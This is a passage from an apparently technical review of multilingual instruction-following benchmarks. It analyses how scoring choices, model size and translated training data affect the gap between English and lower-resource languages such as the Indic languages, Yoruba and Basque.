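Vasileva also found that p falls as constraints are added to a prompt. The models met 70.7% of constraints given alone, and on the curve fitted to their results, each extra constraint multiplies p by about 0.92. If this decline were steeper in one language, performance in that language would fall behind faster as constraints were added. Li and colleagues varied the number of added constraints from zero to five, but they report only whole-prompt scores, which would fall even if p stayed constant.

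If combining requirements were a separate difficulty, whole-prompt scores should be lower than p^k, but they are higher for every model in the table. The table therefore doesn't support Li and colleagues' view that the distance between their two scores is a sign that models can follow individual constraints but struggle to carry out a whole instruction. Their claim that the distance is greatest in low-resource languages holds for GPT-4o (25 points in Swahili, 17 in English) but not for Qwen2.5-7B (9 points in Swahili, 28 in English). With 4.66 requirements, the formula puts the greatest distance at a p of about 66%, and the two scores get closer together as performance rises above or falls below that level.

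The choice of score can change which model has the smaller gap. Scored per requirement, GPT-4o loses 2.8 points from English to Swahili and Gemini 2.0 Flash loses 3.8. Scored per prompt, GPT-4o loses 11.3 points and Gemini loses 8.9. The differences between the models are small enough that chance may play a part, but reporting only one score would make one model look clearly better.

Tests with different numbers of constraints therefore show different gaps even when the underlying ability is the same. The next table applies the formula to GPT-4o's two rates per requirement, 93.6% and 90.8%.

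| Requirements per prompt | English | Swahili | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.6 | 90.8 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 87.6 | 82.4 | 5.2 |
| 4.66 | 73.5 | 63.8 | 9.7 |
| 12 | 45.2 | 31.4 | 13.8 |
| 40 | 7.1 | 2.1 | 5.0 |

The gap grows as requirements are added to a prompt, up to about 12, and then shrinks because the model fails nearly every prompt in both languages. MaXIFE has about 2.1 requirements per prompt, so its whole-prompt gaps should be smaller than XIFBench's for the same model.

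The ratio of failure rates changes much less between per-requirement and per-prompt scoring. GPT-4o fails 1.4 times as often in Swahili as in English per requirement, and 1.5 times as often per prompt. When failures are rare, a prompt with k requirements fails roughly k times as often as a single requirement in either language, so k cancels out of the ratio. The ratio changes more in languages a model handles poorly, where failures are common. For Llama 3.1 70B, it is 3.2 per requirement and 2.2 per prompt.

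### Floors and ceilings

On most tests, an answer that ignores the prompt can still score above zero, because it may happen to avoid a banned word or leave out emoji. On MaXIFE, such answers seem to score about 29%, judging by GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores of 29.3% in Kyrgyz, 29.7% in Malagasy, 30.1% in Zulu and 29.5% in Quechua. GPT-4o's scores in the same four languages range from 40% to 80%.

A floor makes gaps look smaller. One correction treats the floor as zero and stretches the rest of the scale:

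corrected score = (score − floor) / (100 − floor)

Correcting for a floor of 29% lowers GPT-3.5 Turbo's English score from 69.6% to 57% and its Zulu score from 30.1% to less than 2%. The gap grows from 39 points to about 56. The ratio changes more, with the Zulu score falling from 43% of the English score to 3%.

The correction depends on an accurate estimate of the floor, and the 29% figure comes from a single model. The true floor depends on how the model tends to write. GPT-4o used banned words so often in Quechua that it scored only 18% on avoiding them, a constraint that most irrelevant answers would meet. Scoring each of a model's existing answers in a language against the constraints of a different prompt would give a better estimate. This would take almost no extra work for constraints that a program checks, but none of the multilingual tests discussed here reports it.

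Floors also differ between tests. In XIFBench, Qwen2.5-7B meets 10% of requirements in Swahili, so that test's floor is at most 10%. Many of its questions are about content, which an irrelevant answer rarely gets right. A model that scores 70% in English but writes nothing useful in another language would show a gap of about 40 points in MaXIFE and at least 60 in XIFBench.

An easy test can hide an advantage in English when scores are near the maximum. GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 and the two Gemini 3 models all score between 92% and 96% on *IndicIFEval*'s English prompts, but between 70% and 86% in Sanskrit. The best models have almost no room to differ on the English prompts. Harder prompts might show a wider gap, as the table of requirements per prompt suggests, because small differences per constraint matter more when a prompt has many constraints.

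### How precise is a score from 321 prompts?

Another set of 321 prompts of the same kind would give a slightly different score. The usual 95% margin for a score p from n prompts is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

For Llama 3.1 8B in Hindi, p is 0.536 and the margin is plus or minus 5.5 points. For Gemini 3 Flash, the margin is 3.3 points in Hindi and 2.1 in English, because scores near 100% vary less.

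Gemini 3 Flash scores 6.5 points lower in Hindi than in English. If the two languages had separate sets of prompts, the margin of error for that difference would be 3.9 points, so the true gap could plausibly be from about 3 to 10 points. Parallel prompts can narrow this range, because a prompt that is hard in English is often hard in Hindi too, and prompts with the same result in both languages don't contribute to the difference.

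What matters is the number of prompts on which the two languages disagree. If b is the number that the model passed only in English and c the number that it passed only in Hindi, then:

difference = (b − c) / n

margin = 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

Gemini 3 Flash passed 309 prompts in English and 288 in Hindi, so the number it passed only in English (b) exceeds the number it passed only in Hindi (c) by 21. It failed 12 prompts in English. If it also failed all 12 in Hindi, then b is 21, c is 0 and the margin of error is 2.7 points. If it passed all 12 in Hindi, then b is 33, c is 12 and the margin is 4.0 points, no narrower than if each language had been tested on different prompts. The two published scores don't show which case is closer to the truth, so researchers should publish b and c or the results for each prompt.

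Pairing helps most when two scores are close together and far from 100%. Llama 3.3 70B passed 8 more prompts in Hindi than in Bengali, a difference of 2.5 points. If each language had been tested on different prompts, the margin of error on that difference would be 6.4 points. With paired prompts, it would be 2.7 points if the model passed in one language and failed in the other on only 20 of the 321 prompts. That is still larger than the difference, so the data wouldn't show that the model is better in Hindi.

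Averaging over languages improves precision less than it seems to. Gemini 3 Flash's Indic average of 87.5% is based on 4,494 answers, which would give a margin of error of 1 point if they were all independent. But the answers come from only 321 prompts, each translated 14 times. If each prompt had the same result in every language, the extra languages would add no precision and the margin would be 3.6 points. The true margin is somewhere between the two.

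These margins cover only the uncertainty from the choice of prompts. A bad translation or a biased judge would shift the score in the same direction every time, and adding more prompts of the same kind wouldn't fix that.

### Counting languages or counting people

Most published averages give each language equal weight. In *IndicIFEval*, for example, Sanskrit counts as much as Hindi, though Hindi has far more speakers. Weighting by number of speakers can greatly change the result, as it does for GPT-4o's MaXIFE scores in four languages.

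| Language | Speakers (millions, approximate) | GPT-4o's score |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 600 | 78.2 |
| Tamil | 85 | 73.7 |
| Quechua | 7 | 39.5 |
| Kyrgyz | 5 | 80.1 |

GPT-4o's plain average is 67.9%, 18 points below its English score. Its average weighted by speakers is 77.3%, or 9 points below. Weighting halves the gap because Hindi speakers make up 86% of the total. If GPT-4o's Quechua score fell to zero, the weighted average would drop by only 0.4 points, while the plain average would drop by 10.

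The plain average describes how well a model serves a typical language on the list, while the average weighted by speakers describes how well it serves a typical speaker. Both depend on debatable choices. The plain average changes if a study adds more small languages or splits Quechua into its varieties. The weighted average depends on who counts as a speaker, and many people who speak Quechua could also write to a model in Spanish. Weighting by actual use would be circular, since people are less likely to use a model in a language it handles badly. A study can avoid most of these problems by publishing every language's score, so readers can apply their own weights.

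The mix of constraints in a test is another kind of weighting, and it helps explain why results differ on which constraints are hardest for models. In MaXIFE, style and tone held up well across languages, while exact repetition and punctuation suffered. XIFBench found almost the reverse, with format and number constraints holding up best, and style and assumed roles or settings falling most. The fall was clear in Qwen2.5-72B and the smaller GLM-4-9B, but Gemini 2.0 Flash performed almost equally well in every language.

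The two tests define these categories differently. XIFBench leaves out constraints that depend on a particular language, such as word counts, so its number constraints are probably easier to carry over into Swahili. Its judge must answer "no" if a reply has even a minor error or ambiguity, so a reply in clumsy Swahili can fail a question about style. A test with many style questions and a strict judge could therefore show a wide gap for a model that handles bullet points equally well in both languages.

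## Does the gap shrink in larger and newer models?

The gap shrinks in larger and newer models in the languages researchers have tested. On *IndicIFEval*, the smallest Qwen3 model scores 40 points lower in Indic languages than in English, the largest 14 points lower, and Gemini 3 Pro, the best model in the study, 5 points lower. But extra size helps little beyond about 14 billion parameters in the better model families, and a developer's training choices can matter more than size. Nobody appears to have published comparable scores for the leading models of December 2026.

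### The test and the models

The February 2026 study is the most useful on this question because it tests several sizes of the same model on the same prompts in every language. The languages are Assamese, Bengali, Gujarati, Hindi, Kannada, Malayalam, Marathi, Nepali, Odia, Punjabi, Sanskrit, Tamil, Telugu and Urdu. Unless stated otherwise, the scores below are loose prompt-level accuracy on the 321 translated prompts that all 14 languages share with English.

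The researchers tested 18 open-weight models, ranging from 0.6 billion to about 109 billion parameters, and four proprietary models from OpenAI and Google. They used greedy decoding throughout, so each model always picked the most probable token. This removes most of the random variation between runs. But chatbots normally pick among several likely tokens, so the scores don't show how consistently a user would get a good answer.

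### Size within one family

The study covers more sizes of Qwen3, which Alibaba released in 2025, than of any other model family. The gap is the English score minus the average score across the 14 Indic languages.

| Model | English | Indic average | Gap | Hindi | Odia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 65.4 | 25.8 | 39.6 | 30.5 | 22.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 75.4 | 37.5 | 37.9 | 48.3 | 41.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 85.0 | 54.3 | 30.7 | 66.4 | 47.4 |
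| Qwen3-8B | 88.2 | 62.7 | 25.5 | 74.1 | 52.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 87.8 | 71.1 | 16.7 | 78.8 | 74.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 87.2 | 72.8 | 14.4 | 78.5 | 70.4 |

English scores stop rising at 8 billion parameters. The Indic average gains another 8 points at 14 billion, and nearly a fifth of that gain comes from a 22-point jump in Odia. From 14 to 32 billion parameters, the average rises by less than 2 points, and four of the 14 languages get slightly worse.

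In Google's Gemma 3 family, languages catch up with English at different model sizes. The next table shows how many points each language trails English by.

| Model | Hindi | Tamil | Odia | Sanskrit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 27.1 | 32.1 | 55.1 | 43.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6.8 | 14.3 | 43.9 | 37.4 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.1 | 14.3 | 20.3 | 22.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3.2 | 15.0 | 19.0 | 23.4 |

At 4 billion parameters, scores in Hindi are nearly as high as in English, while scores in Odia improve most between 4 and 12 billion. The gap between Tamil and English stops shrinking at 4 billion, where it is still 14 points. At least on this test, the larger models therefore help users who write in Odia a lot but offer little to those who write in Hindi.

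A larger model can have a wider gap. The 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 scores 54.2% in English and 18.3% in the Indic languages, while the 3-billion-parameter version scores 77.6% and 26.9%. The gap grows from 36 points to 51 because the English score rises much more.

*IndicIFEval* concludes that following such instructions requires a minimum number of parameters, and that performance levels off at around 12 to 14 billion, with gains of less than 5 points beyond that. Qwen3 and Gemma 3 do level off, but the weaker families keep improving. The Indic average rises by 22 points between the 8-billion and 70-billion versions of Llama 3.1, and by 14 points between the two sizes of Cohere's Aya Expanse. Any minimum size must also depend on the training, because Gemma 3 4B (60.1%) does about as well in the Indic languages as Llama 3.1 70B (60.6%).

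Qwen3 also levels off on the prompts built from native Indic text. Its average rises from 48.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 70.0% at 14 billion, then falls to 66.0% at 32 billion. The fall is unlikely to be chance, since it appears in 12 of the 14 languages and the test has more than 5,000 native prompts. However, some very weak models score close to Gemini 3 Pro on these prompts, so the fall may reflect what the prompts measure more than how well the larger model follows instructions.

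### Families of similar size

Models of about the same size differ much more in the Indic languages than in English.

| Model and year of release | English | Indic average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **3 to 4 billion parameters** | | | |
| Gemma 3 4B (2025) | 81.9 | 60.1 | 21.8 |
| Qwen3-4B (2025) | 85.0 | 54.3 | 30.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B (2024) | 77.6 | 26.9 | 50.7 |
| **8 billion parameters** | | | |
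| Qwen3-8B (2025) | 88.2 | 62.7 | 25.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | 81.6 | 38.2 | 43.4 |
| Aya Expanse 8B (2024) | 70.4 | 24.4 | 46.0 |
| **27 to 32 billion parameters** | | | |
| Gemma 3 27B (2025) | 88.2 | 76.1 | 12.1 |
| Qwen3-32B (2025) | 87.2 | 72.8 | 14.4 |
| Aya Expanse 32B (2024) | 77.3 | 38.8 | 38.5 |

Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B have almost the same English score, but Gemma, with half as many parameters, scores 22 points higher in the Indic languages. Qwen3-4B scores 3 points higher than Gemma 3 4B in English and 6 points lower in the Indic languages. An English score is therefore a poor predictor of how well a model will do in Gujarati or Telugu, even among models of the same size and year.

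*IndicIFEval* ranks Gemma as the family with the smallest gap, followed by Qwen, Llama and Aya. The ranking averages over all the sizes in each family, which puts Qwen at a slight disadvantage because half of the Qwen3 models have 4 billion parameters or fewer. But Gemma also has a smaller gap than Qwen in both of the table's size groups that include the two families. Aya does worst at both of its sizes, despite its good Hindi, and trails the other families on every category of constraint.

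All the 2025 models in the table have smaller gaps than the 2024 ones. This could mean that newer models are better or that Google and Alibaba put more work into Indic languages than Meta and Cohere did. Two of Meta's 2024 models, Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B, allow a better comparison because they are the same size. From 3.1 to 3.3, the English score rose by 3 points and the Indic average by 11, which cut the gap from 28 points to 20. Gujarati gained 18 points and Sanskrit 16, but Urdu, which was already ahead of the others, gained only 2.

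But newer models aren't always better. Llama 4 Scout, from 2025, has about the same Indic average as Llama 3.3 70B (72.4% and 72.0%) but scores 16 points lower in Sanskrit. It also has a different design that uses only 17 billion of its parameters at a time, so the lower Sanskrit score may come from the design, the training text or both.

### Thinking before answering

Qwen3 gains 5 to 8 points from its thinking mode, about as much as it gains from moving from 8 to 14 billion parameters. According to *IndicIFEval*, the benefit doesn't depend on model size. The smallest model is an exception, since its gap shrinks only from 36 points to 35. The paper suggests that a model with less than a billion parameters may be too small to use its own reasoning.

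Thinking narrows the gap at the other sizes, so it must help more in the Indic languages than in English. This may simply be because there are more Indic failures to correct. Qwen3-14B fails 29% of the Indic prompts and 12% of the English ones, so checking every answer before sending it could correct more than twice as many failures in the Indic languages as in English. One could test whether thinking also solves a problem specific to the Indic languages by comparing its effect on Hindi prompts with its effect on harder English prompts that the model fails equally often.

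It isn't clear whether thinking mode was on for the Qwen3 scores in the main results. If it was, part of Qwen3's lead over Llama and Aya comes from the extra reasoning, which takes more time and computing power, rather than from better knowledge of the languages.

### The strongest models tested

| Model | English | Indic average | Gap | Highest Indic score | Lowest Indic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
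| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.3 | 90.0 | 5.3 | Punjabi, 93.2 | Odia, 86.0 |
| GPT-5 | 95.0 | 88.9 | 6.1 | Hindi, 92.8 | Sanskrit, 80.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.3 | 87.5 | 8.8 | Assamese and Bengali, 90.0 | Sanskrit, 79.4 |
| GPT-5 mini | 91.9 | 79.8 | 12.1 | Hindi, 88.8 | Sanskrit, 70.1 |

GPT-5 mini, the smaller and cheaper version of GPT-5, scores 3 points lower than GPT-5 in English and 9 points lower in the Indic languages. A company that tests both in English and picks the cheaper one could be choosing a much worse model for users who write in Kannada, where the difference is 16 points.

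Hindi has the highest score among the Indic languages in 19 of the 22 models, and the two Gemini models are among the three exceptions. Gemini 3 Pro scores 91.0% in Hindi, slightly lower than in Punjabi, Bengali and Nepali. Sanskrit has the lowest score in 10 models and Odia in seven. In Gemini 3 Pro, the Sanskrit and Odia scores differ by only one prompt.

*IndicIFEval* also compares the four proprietary models with the two open-weight models it considers the best, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. It reports that the open models' gap between English and Hindi is about 3 points, nearly the same as the proprietary models' gap. This doesn't match the main results, where Gemma scores 3 points lower in Hindi than in English and Llama 12 points lower, an average gap of about 8 points, compared with 4 for the proprietary models. The comparison may have used a different score, such as the share of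 individual constraints met, which usually gives smaller gaps.

### Is the gap closing, or has English run out of room?

The gap shrinks at some levels of ability and grows at others. No score can pass 100%, so a gap in points must shrink once English gets close to that limit and the other languages keep improving. The odds ratio, which compares successes per failure in English and another language, is less affected by the limit. A ratio of 1 means there is no gap.

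| Model | English | Indic average | Gap in points | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 65.4 | 25.8 | 39.6 | 5.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 85.0 | 54.3 | 30.7 | 4.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 88.2 | 62.7 | 25.5 | 4.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 87.8 | 71.1 | 16.7 | 2.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 87.2 | 72.8 | 14.4 | 2.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 86.0 | 73.6 | 12.4 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5 | 95.0 | 88.9 | 6.1 | 2.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.3 | 90.0 | 5.3 | 2.3 |

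From Qwen3-0.6B to Qwen3-8B, the gap shrinks by 14 points, but the odds ratio falls only from 5.4 to 4.4. Over this range, the model mostly improves in English and the Indic languages alike. The Indic languages start to catch up substantially between 8 and 14 billion parameters, where the odds ratio drops to 2.9. English scores had not reached the test's limit by then, since GPT-5 scores 7 points higher than any Qwen3 model on the same English prompts. Why Qwen3's English scores stop at 88% is unknown.

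Among the stronger models, the absolute gap shrinks, but the relative disadvantage of Indic languages does not. Gemini 3 Pro's gap is less than half that of Gemma 3 12B, an older and much smaller model, but their odds ratios are almost the same. Gemini 3 Pro has 62% fewer failures than Gemma 3 12B in the Indic languages and 66% fewer in English.

This comparison is imprecise for the best models, because Gemini 3 Pro failed only 15 English prompts. Faulty prompts could also explain some of the remaining Indic failures, but on no more than 7% of prompts in Punjabi and 14% in Sanskrit, because the best model passed all the others.

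### Languages with even less support

The Indic results may not carry over to languages such as Yoruba. IndicIFEval and Marco-Bench-MIF both tested Llama models, and Marco-Bench-MIF includes Nepali and Yoruba. On Marco-Bench-MIF, Llama 3.1 8B scored 49 points lower in Nepali than in English, and 55 points lower in Yoruba. For Llama 3.3 70B, a later and much larger model, the Nepali gap was 17 points, the same as on IndicIFEval, but the Yoruba gap was still 53 points.

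Llama's Yoruba score more than doubled, from 16% to 38%, but its English score rose by almost as many points. This resembles the early part of the Qwen3 table, where scores improve in every language but the weaker languages have yet to catch up. Even Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model in that study, had a Yoruba gap of 28 points. It is unclear whether any model has since narrowed this gap to the 5 or 6 points of the best Indic averages.

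### What is known about the models of late 2026

No instruction-following scores by language appear to be public for GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2, Gemini 4, Kimi K3.1 Pro or Qwen4-Max. The closest available scores are for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, two frontier models from 2025.

When developers report on languages, they tend to test knowledge. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 has results from two multilingual tests. GMMLU is a 42-language version of MMLU, a set of school and university questions. Its languages range from French and German to Yoruba, Igbo and Chichewa. MILU tests knowledge tied to Indian culture in English and ten Indic languages.

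| Model | GMMLU, average of 42 languages | MILU, average of 11 languages |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.0 | 93.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 93.6 | 92.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 92.5 | 92.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 89.0 | 89.3 |

These averages are high enough to rule out a large drop across most languages other than English, but they could still include a very low score in one language. If 41 of the GMMLU languages averaged 95%, the remaining one could be as low as 53%. MILU also leaves out Sanskrit, the language in which GPT-5 did worst at following instructions.

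Even a score for each language wouldn't show whether the gap in following instructions has shrunk, because a model can answer a multiple-choice question correctly without writing a sentence of Yoruba. Anthropic notes in the card that the quality of Claude's output varies by language, but the two tests don't measure that quality.

The announcements of the newest models have no section on languages. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) highlights coding, reasoning and vision, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* covers professional work, computer use, code and cybersecurity. System cards are mostly about safety, so they are not an obvious place for language scores either. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement as the capabilities the company tracks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026)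 includes chapters on health, hallucinations and alignment, and its first nine chapters have no section on languages.

Alibaba's MaXIFE score for Qwen3.5 is closer to the right kind of test, but it too is only an average across languages. The independent tests from 2026 that report very low-resource languages separately measure skills other than instruction following.

It is reasonable to guess that the newest models score at least as well in Hindi and Bengali as Gemini 3 Pro did, since the best models of 2025 already passed more than 90% of the prompts in those two languages. A guess about Sanskrit, Odia or Yoruba would be much less safe. Checking the Indic languages would take little work, because the prompts and checking programs of *IndicIFEval* are public. Testing a model on all 321 shared prompts in English and the 14 Indic languages takes 4,815 answers, with no human graders or AI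 judge.

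## What do training experiments show about the cause?

Training experiments support two causes of the gap. A model seems to need a lot of plain text in a language before training on instructions helps much, and training on badly translated instructions can make it worse at meeting constraints. Nobody appears to have measured how much of the gap each cause explains.

Comparisons between languages can't separate these causes, because a language with more web text usually also has better translation tools, more example instructions and more attention from developers. In an experiment, researchers can change one kind of training data and keep the rest the same.

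### Too little text or too few sound instructions

Developers train a model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. In instruction tuning, it learns from examples that pair a request with a good answer.

Low-resource languages have little of either kind of material. *Aya Dataset* (2024) reported that existing instruction datasets were almost all in English. Fluent speakers wrote new examples in 65 languages for that project, but a much larger companion collection of 513 million examples in 114 languages came from templates and translation.

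The two explanations predict different results when researchers change the training data.

| Change to the training data | If the main problem is too little text | If the main problem is poor instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Add plain text in the language | Large improvement | Little change |
| Use instructions in the language instead of English ones | Little change | Large improvement |
| Repair faulty instructions in the language | Little change | Large improvement |

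Both problems can exist at once. They are also hard to separate completely, because instructions written in Basque are themselves Basque text.

### How translated instructions can harm a model

Sant and colleagues tested the effect of faulty instructions in 50 European languages. They started from Alpaca Cleaned, the public set of English examples that they had sorted by how well each would survive translation, and made three versions in each language:

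- Direct translation, in which a translation model called NLLB translated every part of every example.
- Repaired tasks, in which the language model Gemma 4 31B chose which parts to translate and rewrote the examples that translation would break.
- EuroAlpaca, the final dataset, in which Gemma also checked each repaired example and corrected remaining errors.

The experiment covered four models of 3 to 4 billion parameters, each trained on every version of the data in every language, for a total of 600 training runs. The models' developers had already instruction-tuned all four. For each model and language, the training settings stayed the same across versions, so only the data differed. The table shows strict accuracy on European-IFEval, in percent, averaged over the 50 languages.

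| Model | No extra training | Direct translation | Repaired tasks | EuroAlpaca |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny Aya Global | 42.1 | 29.5 | 44.6 | 49.9 |
| Phi-4 Mini | 25.8 | 19.2 | 26.2 | 29.1 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 25.3 | 18.7 | 27.7 | 29.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 30.5 | 19.6 | 26.3 | 31.0 |
| Average | 30.9 | 21.7 | 31.2 | 34.9 |

Direct translation lowered every model's score by 6 to 13 points. One training example shows why. In English, the task is to correct "You was late to the party." The direct French translation, "Tu étais en retard à la fête", has no mistake, and the reference answer just repeats it. Training on this example therefore teaches the model to copy the input when asked for a correction. EuroAlpaca's version uses "Tu était en retard à la fête", which has a verb error to fix. Grammar and spelling tasks like this make up 42% of the examples that needed rebuilding.

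Direct translation into Albanian also breaks examples whose answer is a database command. It translates the command's keywords, so no database could run the result.

Yet the directly translated data looked helpful on the Aya Evaluation Suite, which compares a model's answers with reference answers. One of its measures, ROUGE-L, scores how much of their word sequence two texts share. Over 36 languages, the average ROUGE-L score rose from 0.124 to 0.203 with direct translation and to 0.223 with EuroAlpaca. A model can probably learn the usual length and wording of answers from flawed examples, and ROUGE-L doesn't check whether an answer has, for example, the three bullet points the user asked for.

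#### Where the improvement came from

EuroAlpaca beat direct translation by 13.2 points on average, with 9.5 points coming from repairing the tasks and 3.7 from the final check. Repair alone only brought the models back to about their original scores, and it left Llama four points below its own. Nearly all of the improvement over the original models came with the final check.

In that check, Gemma had to correct the language and also fix any example whose answer broke an explicit condition, such as the number of items or a ban on certain words. IFEval tests the same kinds of condition, so some of the gain may come from training on answers that follow such conditions more reliably, and have little to do with the language. The experiment had no runs on the English examples, which would have helped to separate the two effects, so it can't show whether EuroAlpaca narrowed the gap to English.

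#### Results by resource level

EuroAlpaca did better than direct translation in all 200 combinations of model and language, so the benefit isn't confined to one resource level, though its size varies. The next table shows Tiny Aya's average scores over 34 of the languages, grouped by Sant and colleagues' token counts.

| Resource level | Languages averaged | Direct translation | Repaired tasks | Gain in points |
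|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 17 | 32.4 | 50.6 | 18.2 |
| Medium | 11 | 30.5 | 43.2 | 12.7 |
| Low | 6 | 23.6 | 35.6 | 12.0 |

Repaired instructions helped Tiny Aya everywhere, but the high-resource languages gained the most points, so the gap between the high and low groups grew from 9 points to 15. Relative to their starting scores, the two groups gained similar amounts, 56% for the high group and 51% for the low one.

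Results can differ between individual languages. EuroAlpaca added 5 points to the original Llama 3.2's score in Lombard, a low-resource language, but less than 1 in Bulgarian, a high-resource one. Differences between high- and low-resource languages are less certain because all the low-resource tests were machine-made.

#### A single run, and a rival dataset

Sant and colleagues trained each combination with only one random seed, so they can't tell how much a score would vary by chance between runs. Chance could easily explain Llama's gain of about half a point over its original score, though not a result that goes the same way 200 times out of 200.

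On the 20 languages that EuroAlpaca shares with Bactrian-X, an older dataset, models trained on Bactrian-X scored 40.1% and those trained on EuroAlpaca scored 38.5%. Sant and colleagues suggest that Bactrian-X may have done better because GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote its answers directly in the target language, although its prompts were translated.

If so, developers may not need such an elaborate fix in languages the answering model handles well. But none of the 20 shared languages is in the low-resource group, and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored near the minimum in all of MaXIFE's low-resource languages, so its answers in such languages would probably make poor training data.

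Models trained on the translated dataset EuroAlpaca scored 2 points higher than those trained on Okapi, which was translated with ChatGPT, on 17 shared languages. They scored 7 points higher than those trained on MITS, which was translated with Google's translation service, on 38 shared languages. The datasets differ in other ways too, so these results don't isolate the effect of the translation method.

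### More text or more instructions in Basque

Common Crawl contains about a thousandth as much Basque text as English. Corral, Sarasua and Saralegi (2024), in *Pipeline Analysis for Developing Instruct LLMs in Low-Resource Languages*, varied both the plain text and the instructions used in training. They continued the pretraining of Llama 3.1 8B on 521 million words of Basque, mixed with some English to preserve its existing abilities. Then they trained it on machine-translated instructions. A native speaker graded the answers to 100 prompts.

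| Extra Basque text | Basque training examples | Correct | Partly correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | None (Meta's own instruction-tuned model) | 6% | 26% |
| No | 518,000 instructions | 14% | 34% |
| Yes | 9,500 instructions | 15% | 33% |
| Yes | 518,000 instructions | 23% | 41% |
| Yes | 518,000 instructions, then 61,000 preference pairs | 30% | 37% |

The model trained on extra text and 9,500 instructions did as well as the one trained on 518,000 instructions and no extra text, so plain text seems to make up for a large shortage of instructions. But the larger instruction set contains about 118 million words of translated Basque, so the model must have learned some of the language from it as well. The two sets also differ in quality, because people wrote the smaller one in English and GPT-4 generated the larger one.

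With 100 prompts, the 9-point benefit of extra text has a margin of error of 6 to 12 points, depending on how often the two models succeeded on the same prompts. Only one person did the grading, which adds further uncertainty.

The preference pairs, which show a model one better and one worse answer to the same prompt, raised the Basque-adapted model's score from 23% to 30% but lowered the score of Meta's unadapted model from 6% to 2%. Although that drop is only four prompts, it fits the idea that later training helps only once a model is competent in the language. Meta's model got 91% right on the English originals of the 100 prompts, 61 points more than the best Basque model got in Basque.

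### Instruction following can transfer from English

*Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (Sainz, Perez and colleagues, 2025) compares 18 variants of Llama 3.1 8B. The variants differ in the starting model and in whether the training data included Basque text, English instructions, Basque instructions or a mixture. The English instructions came from Llama itself, and a Basque-adapted Llama translated them into Basque, so the data could not pass on knowledge from a stronger model.

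The researchers then asked Basque speakers to compare pairs of answers without fixed prompts. About 1,680 people gave 12,890 preferences, which the researchers used to calculate an "arena" score for each model. The table shows Llama 3.1 8B Instruct before and after further training.

| Further training | Average on Basque benchmarks | Arena score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.8% | 722 |
| Basque text and English instructions | 62.3% | 1,038 |
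| Basque text and Basque instructions | 61.5% | 1,050 |
| Basque text and both kinds of instructions | 62.4% | 1,050 |

On the usual arena scale, a lead of 316 points means winning about six out of seven comparisons. The model that gained those 316 points was trained without any Basque instructions. Using Basque instructions instead raised the arena score by only 12 points, which is within the margin of error. Most of what the model had learned about answering requests in English evidently carried over once it had enough Basque text.

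Plain text made the biggest difference when the training data had no Basque instructions, adding up to 12 points on benchmarks and more than 300 in the arena. It helped less when the data included them, which would make sense if Basque instructions also teach the language.

Adding instruction data in either language raised the arena scores of models that began from Llama Instruct by almost 100 points, apparently because it kept them from forgetting how to answer requests while they learned Basque. The amount of data mattered less, since early tests with four million instructions gave results similar to those with one million.

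The 70-billion-parameter version also needed more Basque text. When Sainz and colleagues trained it on the same combination of Basque text and English instructions, its benchmark average rose from 68.1% to 77.5%, a gain almost as large as the smaller model's. In the arena it scored 1,141, close to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 1,153 and below GPT-4o's 1,188.

These results show that a general ability to answer requests transfers, but that ability is broader than meeting constraints. A reader may prefer a fluent, well-informed answer even if it has four bullet points instead of the three requested. The Basque collection also had about 3.5 billion tokens, and the researchers warn that their conclusions may not hold for languages with far fewer resources.

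Other experiments suggest that plain text helps in smaller amounts too, although they don't measure instruction following. In *Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement for Underrepresented Languages in Large Language Models* (2026), Gurgurov, Bäumel and colleagues trained models on up to 100 million tokens in each of 12 languages, including Maltese, Welsh and Nepali. They changed only the parameters most active in each language, at most 1% of the total. The models improved at translation and comprehension without losing general ability. In *BYOL* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model with extra pretraining for Chichewa, a language of southern Africa, outscored Google's Gemma 3 12B on Chichewa benchmarks before any instruction tuning.

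### Tiny Aya changes everything at once

*Tiny Aya* (Salamanca, Abagyan and colleagues, 2026) describes Cohere's attempt to build a small model that works equally well in 70 languages, including Yoruba, Zulu and Wolof. Cohere changed the tokeniser, the pretraining text and the instructions at the same time.

To build the tokeniser, they gave each language a weight:

weight = (d × b) / (sum of d × b over all languages)

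Here d reflects how much training data a language has, and b is a weight for the group of languages that share its family and script. Without b, the languages with the most data would dominate the tokeniser. The tokeniser needs fewer tokens than the Gemma 3 and Qwen3 tokenisers for text in scripts such as Khmer, Telugu and Gujarati.

For pretraining, the team used the same groups to balance the low-resource languages in a 6-trillion-token run. They also translated instructions into languages that lacked them. For some of the data, a model rewrote the translated prompts to sound more natural and fit local culture. Three large models then wrote answers in the target language, and another step combined the best parts of those answers. Like Bactrian-X, this method avoids translating the answers.

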